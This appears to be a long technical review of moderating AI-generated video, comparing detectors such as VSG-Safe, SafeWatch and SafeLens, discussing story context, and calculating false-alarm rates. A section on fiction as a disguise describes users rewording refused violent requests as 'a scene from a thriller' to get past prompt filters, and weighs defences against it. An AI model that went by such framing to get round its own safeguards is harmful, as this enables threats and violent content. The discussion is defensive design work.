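The figures are accuracies, the share of all clips that a detector classified correctly. They support the idea that spreading the evidence over several frames makes detection harder, but the average is a poor summary. NSFWJS was weak even on single-frame clips, presumably because most of the harm was not pornography. Qwen-VL's accuracy was 16 points lower on continuous takes than on single-frame clips, and it fell another 14 points when the take was interrupted.

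The detectors also faced different mixes of clips. Accuracy, recall and F1 together determine what share of the test clips was unsafe:

**unsafe share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / [2 × (1 − F1) × recall]**

For interrupted takes, the published rates imply a share of about 43 percent for MHSC but 67.5 percent for Cloud Infinite, Qwen-VL and VSG-Safe. Neither share matches the even split the paper describes, and the four-detector average combines results from both mixes.

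The comparison between Qwen-VL and VSG-Safe is more reliable because both were tested on the same mix of harmful and harmless clips. On interrupted takes, Qwen-VL's accuracy was 68.8 percent, barely above the 67.5 percent that blocking every clip would have achieved. Its recall was 64.8 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for VSG-Safe. VSG-Safe's advantage is large, but the rates fit a sample of only 80 clips, of which it would have missed three harmful ones and blocked one harmless one.

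On UGVD, an older set of about 2,000 generated videos, VSG-Safe's accuracy fell to 77.2 percent. These videos average only 16 frames, and all belong to the single-frame category, in which VSG-Safe had scored 100 percent. Many of the people and objects in them are blurred or distorted, which probably makes them harder to outline and track. The best of the other detectors, NSFWJS, reached 61.2 percent. The drop suggests that VSG-Safe's near-perfect scores depend partly on the kind of video its creators chose.

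The drop was smaller in other tests. The team made a larger set by the same method, and 3,007 of its videos contained an entity, attribute or relation missing from the original set. VSG-Safe classified 94.6 percent of these correctly, compared with 96.8 percent of the rest. On real footage it scored 99.7 percent for pornography and 97.4 percent for violence, but Qwen-VL came close on both, at 98.4 and 96.8 percent. Much of that footage probably contains frames that show the harm on their own, so high scores on it are weak evidence that a model can link what it sees across shots.

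VSG-Safe also remained accurate when the team inserted unrelated frames to disrupt it. Its accuracy was 95.0 percent with an insertion every 60 frames and 93.8 percent with one after every frame.

### What the graph contributes

To measure how much the relations matter, the team removed them from the graph and ran the classifier again. Accuracy fell by 35.9 percentage points, from 96.7 to 60.8 percent, and F1 fell by 60.5 points. Removing the attributes instead lowered accuracy by 16.9 points.

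Relations carry much of the information that the classifier uses. But the experiment removed all of them, including those visible in a single frame, such as a punch, so it doesn't show how much the links between separate frames contribute. If the team did not retrain the classifier on the reduced graphs, some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar input.

Most of the difficulty seems to be in building the graph. When the team gave GPT-4o the finished graphs and a few examples, it classified 99.4 percent of the videos correctly, slightly more than VSG-Safe's 97.6 percent. VSG-Safe's classifier has only 9.7 million parameters, so it takes much less compute to run than GPT-4o.

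The graph can also pass mistakes on to the classifier. In rare cases, VSG-Safe mistook a remote control for a gun pointed at a person. The classifier receives only the graph, not the frames, so it cannot detect this kind of error. A service could reduce such errors by sending the graph and the relevant frames to a vision-language model for a second check.

Zhang and colleagues similarly added scene graphs to the prompt for 42 videos that were difficult for general models. Qwen-VL's accuracy rose from 42.9 to 95.2 percent. The accuracy of UGCG-Guard, another detector built on a vision-language model, rose from 38.1 to 85.7 percent.

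These gains overstate the value of the graph. The team chose videos on which the models already did badly, so some improvement was likely with any change. The new prompt for Qwen-VL also gave examples of harmful and harmless cases, such as threatening someone with a weapon and handing a weapon over safely. Testing the prompt with those examples but without the graph would have shown how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

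### One frame per event in SafeWatch

Tracking every person and object through a long video takes a lot of computation. *SAFEWATCH* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) instead gives a vision-language model a few well-chosen frames.

SafeWatch first splits the video into events, or stretches in which the behaviour stays much the same, using a small network adapted from the shot boundary detector TransNet V2. An event can span several shots, so people corrected the shot boundaries in 742 videos, mostly by merging neighbouring shots, to create the network's training data. On 74 test videos, the network detected event boundaries with an F1 of 94.6 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for the original TransNet V2.

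SafeWatch then takes one frame from each event. Chen, Pinto and colleagues found that this gave the best balance between accuracy and computation. Their test videos average 61 seconds and 7.4 events, so the model receives about one frame for every eight seconds of video.

The model receives written policies on six kinds of harm along with the frames. A language model normally processes them one after another, and a policy's position can affect how much attention it gets. SafeWatch instead encodes the policies in parallel. Each is encoded with the video and the question but without the other policies, and all of them get equivalent position encodings.

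In InternVL2-8B, the model SafeWatch is built on, the attention a policy received had a correlation of −0.90 with its position in the list, compared with −0.09 in SafeWatch. The correlation between attention and the harm present in the video was 0.01 in InternVL2-8B and 0.73 in SafeWatch.

SafeWatch then discards the visual tokens that matter least. InternVL2 represents each frame with 256 tokens, many of which may show only walls or sky. For policy i and visual token j, SafeWatch calculates a relevance score from the attention values:

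**relevance(i, j) = attention(i, j) / [attention(1, j) + … + attention(n, j)]**

Suppose a patch showing a gun has an attention value of 6 for the violence policy and a total of 4 for the other five policies. Its relevance score for violence is 6/10, or 0.6. For each policy, SafeWatch keeps the tokens with the highest relevance scores. Dropping up to 90 percent of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than one point, but dropping 99 percent lowered it from 72.6 to 55.9 percent.

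A token's relevance to a policy depends on its own content, which could be a weakness in the knife scene. The knife is likely to score highly for violence, but the second person's raised arms might score lower, even though they make the knife a threat. Keeping a large share of the tokens reduces the risk of discarding those that show the arms.

### What one frame can lose

A frame from each event preserves the order of events but not the order of actions within an event. If SafeWatch treats the bridge video from earlier as one event, the model might receive only a frame of someone astride the railing. That frame would not show whether the person was climbing out or back.

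The knife scene could cause a similar problem. The splitter may merge consecutive shots, so it might reasonably treat the whole scene as one event. The selected frame could then show the knife or the frightened person, but not both, because they never appear in the same frame. Splitting the scene at every cut or taking one frame from each shot within an event would avoid this.

One of the annotated videos in the team's dataset shows how much depends on where the boundaries fall. A surveillance camera films an alley, and the annotation divides the footage into four events:

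| Time (seconds) | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | People walk past a parked bicycle | None |
| 14–36 | A man walks slowly by, glancing around | None |
| 36–56 | He pulls at the bicycle | Stealing |
| 56–65 | He lifts one end and drags it away | Stealing |

With these boundaries, four frames might be enough to recognise the theft. A single frame of the man pulling at the bicycle might not be enough, because he could be the owner freeing it from a rack. The earlier glances make theft more likely, and the dragging makes it even clearer. If the splitter treated the last three stretches as one event, the model might miss most of this evidence.

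SafeWatch's overall results don't show how often this happens. On the real videos in the team's benchmark, its average accuracy was 72.6 percent, compared with 43.4 percent for GPT-4o and 29.1 percent for the original InternVL2-8B. On generated videos it scored 72.0 percent. Most of the improvement over InternVL2-8B came from training, since that model reached 62.0 percent after ordinary training on the same data, without the parallel policies or the pruning.

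Removing SafeWatch's policy encoding lowered its accuracy to 65.2 percent, and removing pruning lowered it to 69.9 percent. A similar test with two or three frames per event, on videos whose harm depends on several shots, would show how much accuracy SafeWatch loses by using only one.

### A fast check before slower reasoning

SafeWatch applies similar effort to obvious and difficult cases, whereas *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, May 2026) gives every video a quick check and reserves slower reasoning for uncertain ones.

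SafeLens samples between two and 20 frames, at no more than one per second. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, processes the frames together with the policies. Without waiting for the model to write an answer, a probe reads its internal features and gives a probability for each of seven classes (six kinds of harm and "safe"). If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that class and stops.

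Otherwise, a separate model writes a caption for each frame. SafeLens adds the captions and the probe's probabilities to the prompt for Qwen3-VL-2B, which writes out its reasoning before choosing a class.

The quick probe takes about 0.04 seconds, captioning 0.55 seconds, and the written reasoning 4.45 seconds. On the validation videos, the probe was enough to decide 67.4 percent of cases, and about 94.9 percent of those decisions were correct. On the test videos, the whole system averaged 1.76 seconds per clip, compared with 9.52 seconds for the much larger Gemma4-31B on the same hardware.

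A service can make SafeLens faster by lowering the threshold. At 0.6, the average time on the validation videos fell to 0.41 seconds with no loss of accuracy. The best threshold may differ for other videos, since the probe was less accurate on the test videos.

The test set contained 535 generated clips from the SafeWatch benchmark. The next table shows each model's average accuracy over the seven classes and the share of harmless clips it classified as safe. Guessing would give an average accuracy of about 14 percent.

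| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmless clips called safe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| SafeLens, quick check only | 73.1 | 87.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.9 | 87.1 |
| SafeWatch | 59.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9 | 88.5 |

SafeWatch's score is lower here than in its own paper partly because Nahin and colleagues counted harmless clips as a separate class, whereas Chen, Pinto and colleagues had included them within each category of harm.

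SafeLens had the highest average, but the team had trained it on the SafeWatch dataset after filtering out examples that seemed mislabeled. The general models had not been trained for this task, and some of the categories are hard to apply without examples. SafeLens classified 76.4 percent of the misinformation clips correctly, for instance, compared with 16.4 percent for GPT-5.4. On violence, the class that includes threats, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 84.1 to 65.7 percent. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since this test.

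The slower reasoning raised average accuracy by 3.6 points but also caused more false alarms. The quick check alone labeled 12.4 percent of harmless clips as harmful, compared with 20.5 percent for the full system.

### How much the captions help

Nahin and colleagues ran the reasoning stage on every clip, with and without its two extra inputs. With only the frames, it averaged 69.7 percent. Adding captions alone raised the average to 71.3 percent, adding the probe's probabilities alone raised it to 75.4 percent, and adding both raised it to 76.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from the probe's probabilities.

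Captions can still supply useful context. In one example, the model labelled a video of a woman dancing as sexual content until the captions identified the room as a dance studio. But the captioning model describes each frame separately. For the knife scene, the captions might be "a man holds a knife", "a knife" and "a man raises his arms", which don't show whether the video contains one man or two. The reasoning model also receives the frames, so it can compare the faces and clothes, but SafeLens doesn't require it to.

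The sampling rate limits what either stage can use. The test clips average about six seconds, so SafeLens inspects about six frames of each. If the knife appears for only half a second, the chance of sampling it is at most 50 percent. In a one-minute video, the 20-frame limit leaves about three seconds between frames.

The quick check can also stop the slower reasoning from running when it would help. If the probe assigns a 95 percent probability to the knife scene being a cookery video, SafeLens releases it without further analysis. The probe has access to features from the whole sequence of frames, so it could learn to recognise such scenes. But neither Nahin and colleagues nor Chen, Pinto and colleagues reported results by shot mode, so it is unknown how well SafeLens and SafeWatch detect threats spread across several shots.

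### Order, identity and cause

The three systems differ in how much information they preserve about the order and causes of events and the identity of people and objects.

| System | Order | Identity | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSG-Safe | Helps to infer relations, but the graph has no times | Each entity has a number | A relation such as "threatens" |
| SafeWatch | Kept between events, lost within them | Left to the model | Left to the model |
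| SafeLens | Kept between sampled frames | Left to the model | Written reasoning, for uncertain clips only |

VSG-Safe preserves identity best, which is what the knife scene most requires. Suppose one video shows a man stabbing someone who then falls, and another shows a man falling and a bystander then stabbing his attacker. The identity numbers allow the graph to record who did what to whom in each video. VSG-Safe is weaker on order. Its transformer uses frame order to predict relations, but the entries in the graph don't record times. If two videos differ only in which of two actions came first, their graphs may be identical unless a relation label captures the difference.

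SafeWatch and SafeLens give the frames to a vision-language model in order, so they can distinguish such videos if the sampled frames show the difference. Neither keeps an explicit record of identity. A strong model may still recognise the same person in two frames, but it could mix up people who look alike or fail to recognise someone whose clothes change because of a generation error.

None of the three observes a cause directly. If a man slices bread in one shot and a woman recoils in the next, she may be afraid of the knife, or she may have seen a spider in another room. VSG-Safe could add a threat to the graph in either case. A good test would pair each threatening video with a harmless one that has the same knife and recoil but gives the woman another reason to be afraid. Zhang and colleagues' results on interrupted takes appear to include only 26 harmless clips, too few to show how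 often the system adds a threat that isn't there.

A service could combine the designs by running a quick check on every clip and building a scene graph only for the uncertain ones. VSG-Safe takes 0.124 seconds per frame, or about 12 seconds for a 97-frame clip. If a third of clips needed it, it would add an average of about four seconds per clip. A vision-language model could then use the graph to keep track of who is who. It could also use time-stamped frames to follow the order of events and check whether an object labeled as a gun is really a remote control.

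## Fiction, purpose and story context

A moderator can correctly recognize that one person in a video is threatening another with a knife and still reach the wrong verdict, because the two may be actors in a play. The moderator also needs the story context, which is anything in the rest of the clip, its sound and the request that helps explain what a moment means.

An identical two-second shot of a hand raising a kitchen knife could appear in three different clips. In a cooking lesson, a voice explains how to split a squash, and the next shot shows the two halves. In a stage rehearsal, the next shot shows two actors holding scripts while a director asks them to repeat the line. In a threat, a voice gives a neighbour's full name and address and says that she is next.

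A classifier that receives only the knife shot must give all three clips the same score, say 0.60, however well it follows the hand's movement. As with the person on the bridge, no threshold can then separate them. The clips differ in their neighbouring shots and soundtracks.

### What a clip shows and what it does

All three clips depict a raised knife, but they use the picture for different purposes. The most important purposes for a moderator are these:

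| Purpose | Example with the raised knife | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Depicting | An actor threatens another in a play | The stage, the scripts, the director |
| Condemning | A charity's film follows a stabbing victim's family | The aftermath and the narration |
| Teaching | A cook splits a squash | Spoken or written instructions |
| Threatening | A voice names a neighbour | A real person as the target |
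| Glorifying | Music and slow motion make an attacker a hero | The tone and the ending |

A clip can have several purposes at once. A film that condemns a bombing also teaches viewers to build the bomb if it shows every step in usable detail. Whether teaching is harmful depends on the lesson, since a cook and a would-be attacker could both learn from a video about knives. A moderator therefore can't judge a clip by one purpose alone and has to check for a threat or a dangerous lesson even when the clip is plainly a story.

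A moderator cannot know what the maker intended and can only judge what the clip and the request make likely. This limit matters less for threats, because a neighbour who receives a threatening video has good reason to be afraid even if the sender meant it as a joke.

Companies already consider purpose in their rules. Adobe allows some depictions of violence and gore if they suit the age of a service's audience and the visibility of the content. It never allows anyone to promote, glorify or incite violence, so even a mild image can be unacceptable because of its purpose. It also bans graphic violence, whatever its purpose.

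Runway's usage policy, updated in March 2026, treats purpose differently depending on the harm. It prohibits content made "with the aim of harassing, bullying, intimidating" others, which would cover the threat to the neighbour. But for terrorism, self-harm and animal abuse, it prohibits depiction as well as promotion. Read literally, that rule would stop a film-maker from showing a terrorist attack to condemn it.

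### The Kuleshov effect

Film editors rely on viewers to interpret each shot by the shots around it. The classic demonstration comes from Lev Kuleshov, a Russian film-maker of the 1910s and 1920s. By most accounts, he alternated one shot of an actor's expressionless face with shots of a bowl of soup, a girl in a coffin and a woman on a divan. Audiences believed the actor's expression changed each time. This tendency to draw more meaning from two shots in sequence than from either alone is called the Kuleshov effect.

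Kuleshov's original demonstration is poor evidence because no copy of the film survives, and he and his collaborator Vsevolod Pudovkin gave different accounts of it. Later attempts to repeat it had problems too. *How Context Influences Our Perception of Emotional Faces*, a behavioural study of the effect, describes one experiment that found no effect, perhaps because it used only a single trial and was unlikely to detect a real one. It describes another that departed from Kuleshov's method in several details.

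The same paper describes a more careful replication, in which 36 people each watched 24 short sequences that paired a neutral face with something suggesting happiness, sadness, hunger, fear or desire, or with nothing emotional. A slow zoom made the still faces look more like film. The participants rated how pleasant and how intense the person's emotion was, then chose a name for it from a list. Both the ratings and the names shifted by a statistically significant amount in the direction the context suggested.

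Photographs with a zoom are still not much like a film. *Reexamining the Kuleshov effect* used sequences made from real film material, showing a face, then a scene, then the face again. The researchers first collected baseline ratings of the neutral faces. Emotional scenes changed how viewers rated the faces, whether they watched on a laptop or inside an MRI scanner.

The Kuleshov effect also occurs with still photographs. In *An examination of the Kuleshov effect using still photographs*, Mullennix, Barber and Cory (2019) showed people a pleasant or unpleasant photograph, followed by a photograph of an actor's neutral face. Participants called more of the faces "happy" after pleasant pictures, and more of them "sad" or "fearful" after unpleasant ones. Nothing indicated that the pictures were connected, and participants had to remember the first picture for at least ten seconds.

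That delay matters for moderation because a moderator that judges a few seconds at a time would miss context that still affects a viewer. But the result also suggests that the effect may occur because people carry a mood over from one picture to the next, without working out a story that links them.

Researchers have found that context changes how people judge the same face, but they disagree about whether it changes which emotion people see. Szaszkó and Loebus (2026), in *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization*, conclude that it changes only how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion seems. This conflicts with the findings of Mullennix and colleagues and the 36-person replication, in which context changed the emotion people named.

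These experiments suggest that if a shot of a calm face follows the raised knife, viewers may well see concentration in the cooking lesson and menace in the threat. But the studies measured the emotions viewers saw in faces, not whether they judged a clip harmful, and a statistically significant change in a rating can be small. The results are a reason to show a moderator the neighbouring shots, but they don't show how many verdicts those shots would change.

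### How film classifiers judge a whole work

Film classification bodies have long judged scenes as parts of a whole. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which sets film age ratings in the United Kingdom, considers context, tone and impact as well as what appears on screen. Its entry for *Runner* (2026), a 98-minute action comedy, is typical, with a summary that reads "strong bloody violence, injury detail, language, threat" and longer notes explaining each item.

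The notes list gun and knife threat under "threat and horror", stabbings under "violence", and wounds under "injury detail". A frame classifier with one score for violence merges all three, so it can't distinguish a film in which people wave knives from one in which they stab someone.

The BBFC also describes the scenes of threat as "frequent" and "sustained". These words can't describe a single frame, and only someone who has watched the whole film can judge whether they are accurate. According to the notes, some of the threat is directed at a critically ill child, which makes the same weapons more disturbing.

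The BBFC classified a trailer of two minutes and 22 seconds as a separate work, a month before it classified the film. A trailer can contain the same shots as the film without the scenes that explain them, so it makes sense to judge what the audience will watch. By that standard, the two-second knife shot, when shown alone, should be judged separately from the rehearsal that contains it.

Two differences limit what a video service can borrow from this practice. The BBFC's examiners receive a finished film, while a service may receive a single shot from an unedited one. The BBFC can also give a film an age rating and a warning, while many moderators can only block or release a video. A service that knows its users' ages can set different limits for different ages, and OpenAI moved towards this by setting stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18.

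### Runway's change of policy

In November 2026, Runway rewrote its rules on fictional violence. According to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), an account of the company's announcement, Runway now explicitly allows sword fights, gunfights and horror sequences unless they are designed to cause real-world harm. The change seems to respond to film-makers who found the moderation inconsistent or too strict for ordinary genre work.

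The March policy had prohibited "graphic violence" without mentioning fiction or saying whether a sword fight counted. On an earlier help page, *Why is my input getting content moderated?*, Runway told users that it could not exempt any account or subject "regardless of the intent of your input or final project." That rules out special permissions, but the moderation system may still have considered the story, since a classifier could take account of a stage and scripts without exempting anybody.

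It is also unclear how much the moderation changed. Runway presented the update as bringing its written rules closer to what its systems already did. A film-maker can now point to a rule when the service blocks a sword fight, but may find that it blocks them just as often.

Gen-ai.news reports that the firm limits remain, and gives as examples graphic gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and material that sexualises minors. The words "without context" make it unclear whether context can now excuse some of the gore that Runway prohibited outright in March, such as dismemberment and exposed organs. If it can, a surgeon's training film might be allowed, and so might a horror film with the same images, but both would be prohibited if the March rule still holds in full.

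Users can now report when Runway blocks acceptable content and when it releases content it should have blocked. Even before the new policy, Runway's *How can I provide feedback if I think I'm receiving improper content moderation warnings?* described a feedback button on the error message for a blocked video. Staff would use the feedback to improve the system, and the user was expected to change the request and try again. This helps later users more than the person whose rehearsal was blocked, who has no promise that anyone will reverse the decision.

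A review of the public policies of 14 popular generative AI tools found that few explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision, according to the University of Chicago. User reports are especially useful for fiction, because the film-maker knows what the scene is for and the moderator has to guess. But people report only the errors they notice, so the number of complaints doesn't measure the rate of wrongful blocking.

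### Judging the request and the video together

A video service has the request that produced the video, which is evidence a film classifier lacks. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this evidence in *SAFESORA*, a dataset of 57,333 request-video pairs from 14,711 requests. Human annotators judged each request and its video as a pair and marked any of 12 kinds of harm that applied. The team based these categories partly on the American film rating system.

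In one example, the request is for a man injecting himself with drugs, but the video shows only a man holding a syringe. Without the request, the man could be a doctor. Dai and colleagues count the request and video together as harmful because the request makes it a video about drug abuse.

This is debatable, because later viewers won't see the request. They will see a man with a syringe and may take him for a doctor. The knife example is a better argument for judging the request and the video together. Suppose a user asks for a video to frighten a neighbour, and the result shows only the raised knife. The user can send it with a text message that names her. The service would have helped to make a threat that it could detect only from the request.

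Another pair shows that the generator can be at fault. A user asks for a home for an African American, and the video shows a Black person and a pig. The request and the video could each be innocent, but the team considers the combination discriminatory. A service that blocks this video has no reason to punish the user.

A suspicious request doesn't always produce a harmful video either. About 49 percent of the requests in the dataset could lead to harmful videos, but only 23.7 percent of the pairs received a harm label. In a separate test of four open generators with prompts written to elicit harm, most of the harmless videos came from generators failing to follow the prompt. A moderator that judged only the request would have blocked those videos even though they were harmless.

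The team also trained a vision-language model, Video-LLaVA, on the pairs to act as a moderator. It agreed with human judgments 82.94 percent of the time. But a moderator that called every pair safe would have agreed about 76 percent of the time, assuming that agreement means giving the same verdict of safe or harmful and that the test set had the same proportion of safe and harmful pairs as the whole dataset.

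The result doesn't show how much the request helped, because it covers only a model that received both. The request may seldom have been decisive. GPT-4o agreed well with the annotators about harm, and the team suggests that a single frame was enough for most of those judgments. Pairs like the syringe may therefore be rare in this dataset, even if they are where a service most needs the request.

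### When context makes a video worse

Besides clearing a suspicious picture, context can show that an innocent-looking one is harmful. In *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches Inappropriately Touching Young Athletes*, Dupré (2026) reported that Facebook was hosting many accounts devoted to such videos, set in gyms and dance studios. When users flagged the videos, Facebook's owner, Meta, answered that they did not violate its standards. It reversed that decision after Dupré followed up.

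Coaches sometimes touch athletes to correct a position, so a single frame of a hand on a gymnast's back may look like ordinary training. The touch takes on a different meaning in the full video, where the contact continues without any purpose in the exercise, the man has authority over the athlete, and the athlete reacts as if it were normal. One critic quoted by Dupré considers the videos abuse material because they sexualise and normalise abuse by coaches.

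Context doesn't explain all of Meta's mistake. Some of the videos showed contact so plainly sexual that a good classifier or a human reviewer should have recognised it from a single frame. The case is better evidence that context can mislead moderators about the milder videos, where a moderator who looked no further could have accepted the gym and the coach as an innocent explanation.

Sometimes the context that shows a video is harmful lies outside the video. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on TikTok and X that posted little besides these videos. One X account had published dozens since mid-October 2025, most about ten seconds long. A single clip of a strangling could come from a thriller, so a moderator who judged only that clip might allow it. Dozens of similar clips with no surrounding story make that explanation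 much less likely.

A video generation service doesn't know where the user will post a video, but it does have the user's other requests. If someone has asked for the same attack forty times with different victims, the service has grounds to doubt that the next one is a scene from a film. A user might also repeat a request because the generator keeps getting the scene wrong, so repetition alone is a reason to look closer rather than to block.

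### Fiction as a disguise

If a safety system allows violent footage when it is part of a story, people who want the footage will add a story to their request. A user who is refused a stabbing can ask for it again as "a scene from a thriller". Rewording already gets many harmful requests past prompt filters, and this kind takes no skill. The user can also cut the story out of the video afterwards and keep only the stabbing.

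This is the main objection to using story context, and a service can partly answer it by limiting how much a story can excuse. Suppose a moderator lowers the score of a violent shot when it finds a supporting story. Write s for the original score, τ for the threshold, e for the allowance that the story earns and E for the largest allowance possible:

**block the clip if s − e > τ, where e is between 0 and E**

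With a threshold of 0.45 and a largest allowance of 0.25, the score for the raised knife in the rehearsal drops from 0.60 to 0.35, and the clip passes. If the same play includes a realistic severed head that scores 0.95, the score drops only to 0.70 and the moderator blocks the clip. A user who invents a story can therefore get some borderline violence past the moderator, but not extreme gore. The same limit also blocks the severed head in a genuine horror film.

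The allowance should apply only to harms that the service permits people to depict. Runway's new policy includes ordinary fictional violence in that group. A threat to a real person doesn't belong there, because staging it as a performance doesn't make the neighbour any safer. The moderator therefore needs a separate check for threats that applies regardless of the story. With that check, the cooking lesson and the rehearsal pass, but the threat fails even if the user adds a curtain, two scripts and the word "rehearsal".

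The separate check will still make mistakes. A character in a genuine play may threaten someone called John Smith, and many real people have that name. A home address, a recognisable face or a request that mentions "my neighbour" would make a real target more likely. Without such evidence, the moderator must either block some plays or release some threats.

No story should make certain kinds of content acceptable, the clearest being the sexualisation of children. A rule without exceptions removes the incentive to invent a story to get around it. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the European Union has reached an agreement to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual and intimate content.

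One way to decide which harms belong in this group is to imagine that someone has cut the scene out of its story. The raised knife from a rehearsal does little harm on its own, because anyone could get the same picture from a cooking video. A sexual video of a real person who didn't consent does the same damage with or without the scenes around it. Gore falls between these two cases. A severed head may upset people who come across it unprepared, but much depends on where it appears, which is a reason for age limits and warnings.

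Rules without exceptions also block some innocent videos. Runway's March policy prohibits showing minors taking part in "harmful or dangerous acts" and applies a stricter standard to other content when a child appears. A strict moderator might block a school play rehearsal in which a twelve-year-old raises a knife, or even a cooking lesson in which a child does the cutting. Someone still has to judge from context what counts as dangerous.

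The annotators for *SAFESORA* also seem to have been stricter about gore involving children. They marked two videos of bloody astronaut corpses as safe, and the request for those videos included the word "cinematic". They marked two videos of an evil baby in a bath of blood as harmful, even though a language model had toned down the request for one of them until the blood resembled cranberry juice. Four videos are too few to establish a pattern, and the astronaut videos may have turned out less gory than the request.

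A service can also disregard a story that appears only in the request. If a user asks for a rehearsal but the clip shows a knife and a voice names the neighbour, with no actors, scripts or director, the service makes no allowance for fiction. This stops users who simply add a few words to the request without changing what appears on screen. A more determined user can ask the generator to add a stage, which takes very little extra effort. The service then has to rely on the limit on the allowance and the separate check for threats.

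Honest film-makers may find this requirement harder to meet than people with something to hide, because they often generate a film one shot at a time and join the shots later. A two-second shot of a raised knife for a thriller shows no stage or plot, so it gets no allowance, and the moderator blocks it with a score of 0.60. The film-maker could upload the neighbouring shots or the script, but so could anyone else, and neither would prove how the shot will finally be used.

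A simpler rule would set a higher threshold for blocking ordinary weapons, so that a raised knife is allowed without any story, and require a visible story only for bloodier shots. This would allow the cooking lesson, the rehearsal and the film-maker's single shot. It would also let someone generate the knife shot to send to a neighbour with a written threat, unless something in the request revealed that plan.

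## False alarms: how they build up and what has been measured

Blocking a cooking lesson because of a raised knife is a false alarm. A classifier that rarely misjudges a single picture can still raise many false alarms on video, because under the any-frame rule one misjudged frame is enough to block the clip. The number of false alarms depends on how errors combine across frames and on which harmless clips people make.

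### How frame errors add up

Write p for the chance that a classifier scores a frame of a harmless clip above the threshold. If its errors on different frames are independent, it passes all n inspected frames with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The moderator's false positive rate is then

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If the classifier wrongly flags one frame in 1,000, a moderator that inspects eight frames per clip will block 0.8 percent of harmless clips. One that inspects all 192 frames of an eight-second clip will block 17.5 percent. Bringing that down to 3 percent would require a classifier that wrongly flags only about one frame in 6,300.

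False alarms also add up across classifiers. According to OpenAI, the first Sora had separate output filters for sexual content, minors, violence and misuse of a person's likeness. If four such filters each blocked 1 percent of harmless clips, and their errors were independent, together they would block 3.9 percent.

Frame errors are not independent, though. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a classifier that mistakes ketchup for blood in one frame will probably do so in the next. Some harmless clips are also much easier to misjudge than others, so a classifier may flag many frames of a boxing match and none of a sunset.

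The next table gives the false positive rate under three assumptions. In each case the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all harmless frames.

| How the errors fall | 8 frames inspected (%) | 192 frames inspected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8 | 17.5 |
| In runs of 12 frames that share a verdict | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| All in one clip out of 100 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With runs of 12 frames, the classifier has only 16 separate chances to be wrong across the 192 frames. The eight inspected frames are far enough apart to fall in different runs. In the last row, the classifier flags a tenth of the frames in the difficult clips and none in the others, so inspecting more frames can never block more than 1 percent of harmless clips.

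However, classifiers don't always label similar frames the same way. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on sets of video frames that human experts had judged to look alike. The small differences between these frames lowered accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on another. Those classifiers are old, and they identified objects rather than judging safety. If safety classifiers are similarly inconsistent, checking every frame will produce some false alarms that sparser sampling would have avoided, but far fewer than the formula for independent errors predicts.

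### A test on 225 harmless videos

Cao, Ding and colleagues measured false alarms on 225 videos that their generator made from everyday prompts, including requests from real users. The generator released each video in seven chunks, and a check could interrupt it at any point.

| Check | Frames scored per video | Videos interrupted | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image moderator, 2 frames per second | 11.0 | 2 | 0.9 |
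| Image moderator, 16 frames per second | 80.3 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 80.1 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Video model on suspicious chunks only | 5.3 | 1 | 0.4 |

The image moderator also interrupted two videos at one frame per second, two at four, and three at eight. If its errors on individual frames were independent, going from 11 frames per video at the lowest rate to 80 at the highest would have raised the number of interruptions from two to about 14. It rose only to three, which suggests that the errors cluster in a few videos.

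This is weak evidence, partly because the team tuned each check separately, with a limit on how much it could affect harmless videos. The moderator that inspected more frames may therefore have had a more lenient threshold. The counts are also very small. Two interruptions in 225 videos are compatible with a true rate of 0.2 to 3.2 percent, and four with a rate of 0.7 to 4.5 percent.

Each video accounts for 0.4 percentage points, so the difference between 0.9 and 1.3 percent is one video. Cao, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't distinguish between two rates below 2 percent. The results therefore don't show that 16 frames per second causes more false alarms than 2 does, or that the video model causes more than the image moderator.

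The video model interrupted one video when it checked only the chunks that a small detector inside the generator had flagged as suspicious, compared with four when it checked every chunk. That difference could also be chance, but checking fewer chunks plausibly gave the video model fewer opportunities to make a mistake. When the small detector stopped videos by itself, it interrupted ten, or 4.4 percent.

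Some of these interruptions may have been correct. The team counted a video as harmless if its prompt asked for nothing harmful, but the team's automatic labels marked harm in seven of the 225 videos.

Those labels also indicate how errors combine. The team set them to flag about 1 percent of chunks from harmless prompts, and they flagged 0.89 percent of the chunks used for fitting. At that rate, if errors were independent, they would flag about 6.1 percent of videos with seven chunks each. They flagged 7 of the 225 videos (3.1 percent), about half the expected share, although seven videos are again too few for a precise estimate.

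### When unsafe clips are rare

A service that blocks only a small share of harmless clips can still block more harmless clips than unsafe ones. Suppose users make a million clips and 1 percent are unsafe. A moderator with a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 unsafe clips and 29,700 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 24 percent, so about three out of four blocks are mistakes.

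In general, if u is the share of clips that are unsafe, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

**precision = ru / [ru + f(1 − u)]**

The table uses a recall of 95 percent throughout.

| Unsafe share of clips (%) | Precision if f is 3% | Precision if f is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 95% |
| 1 | 24% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 16% |

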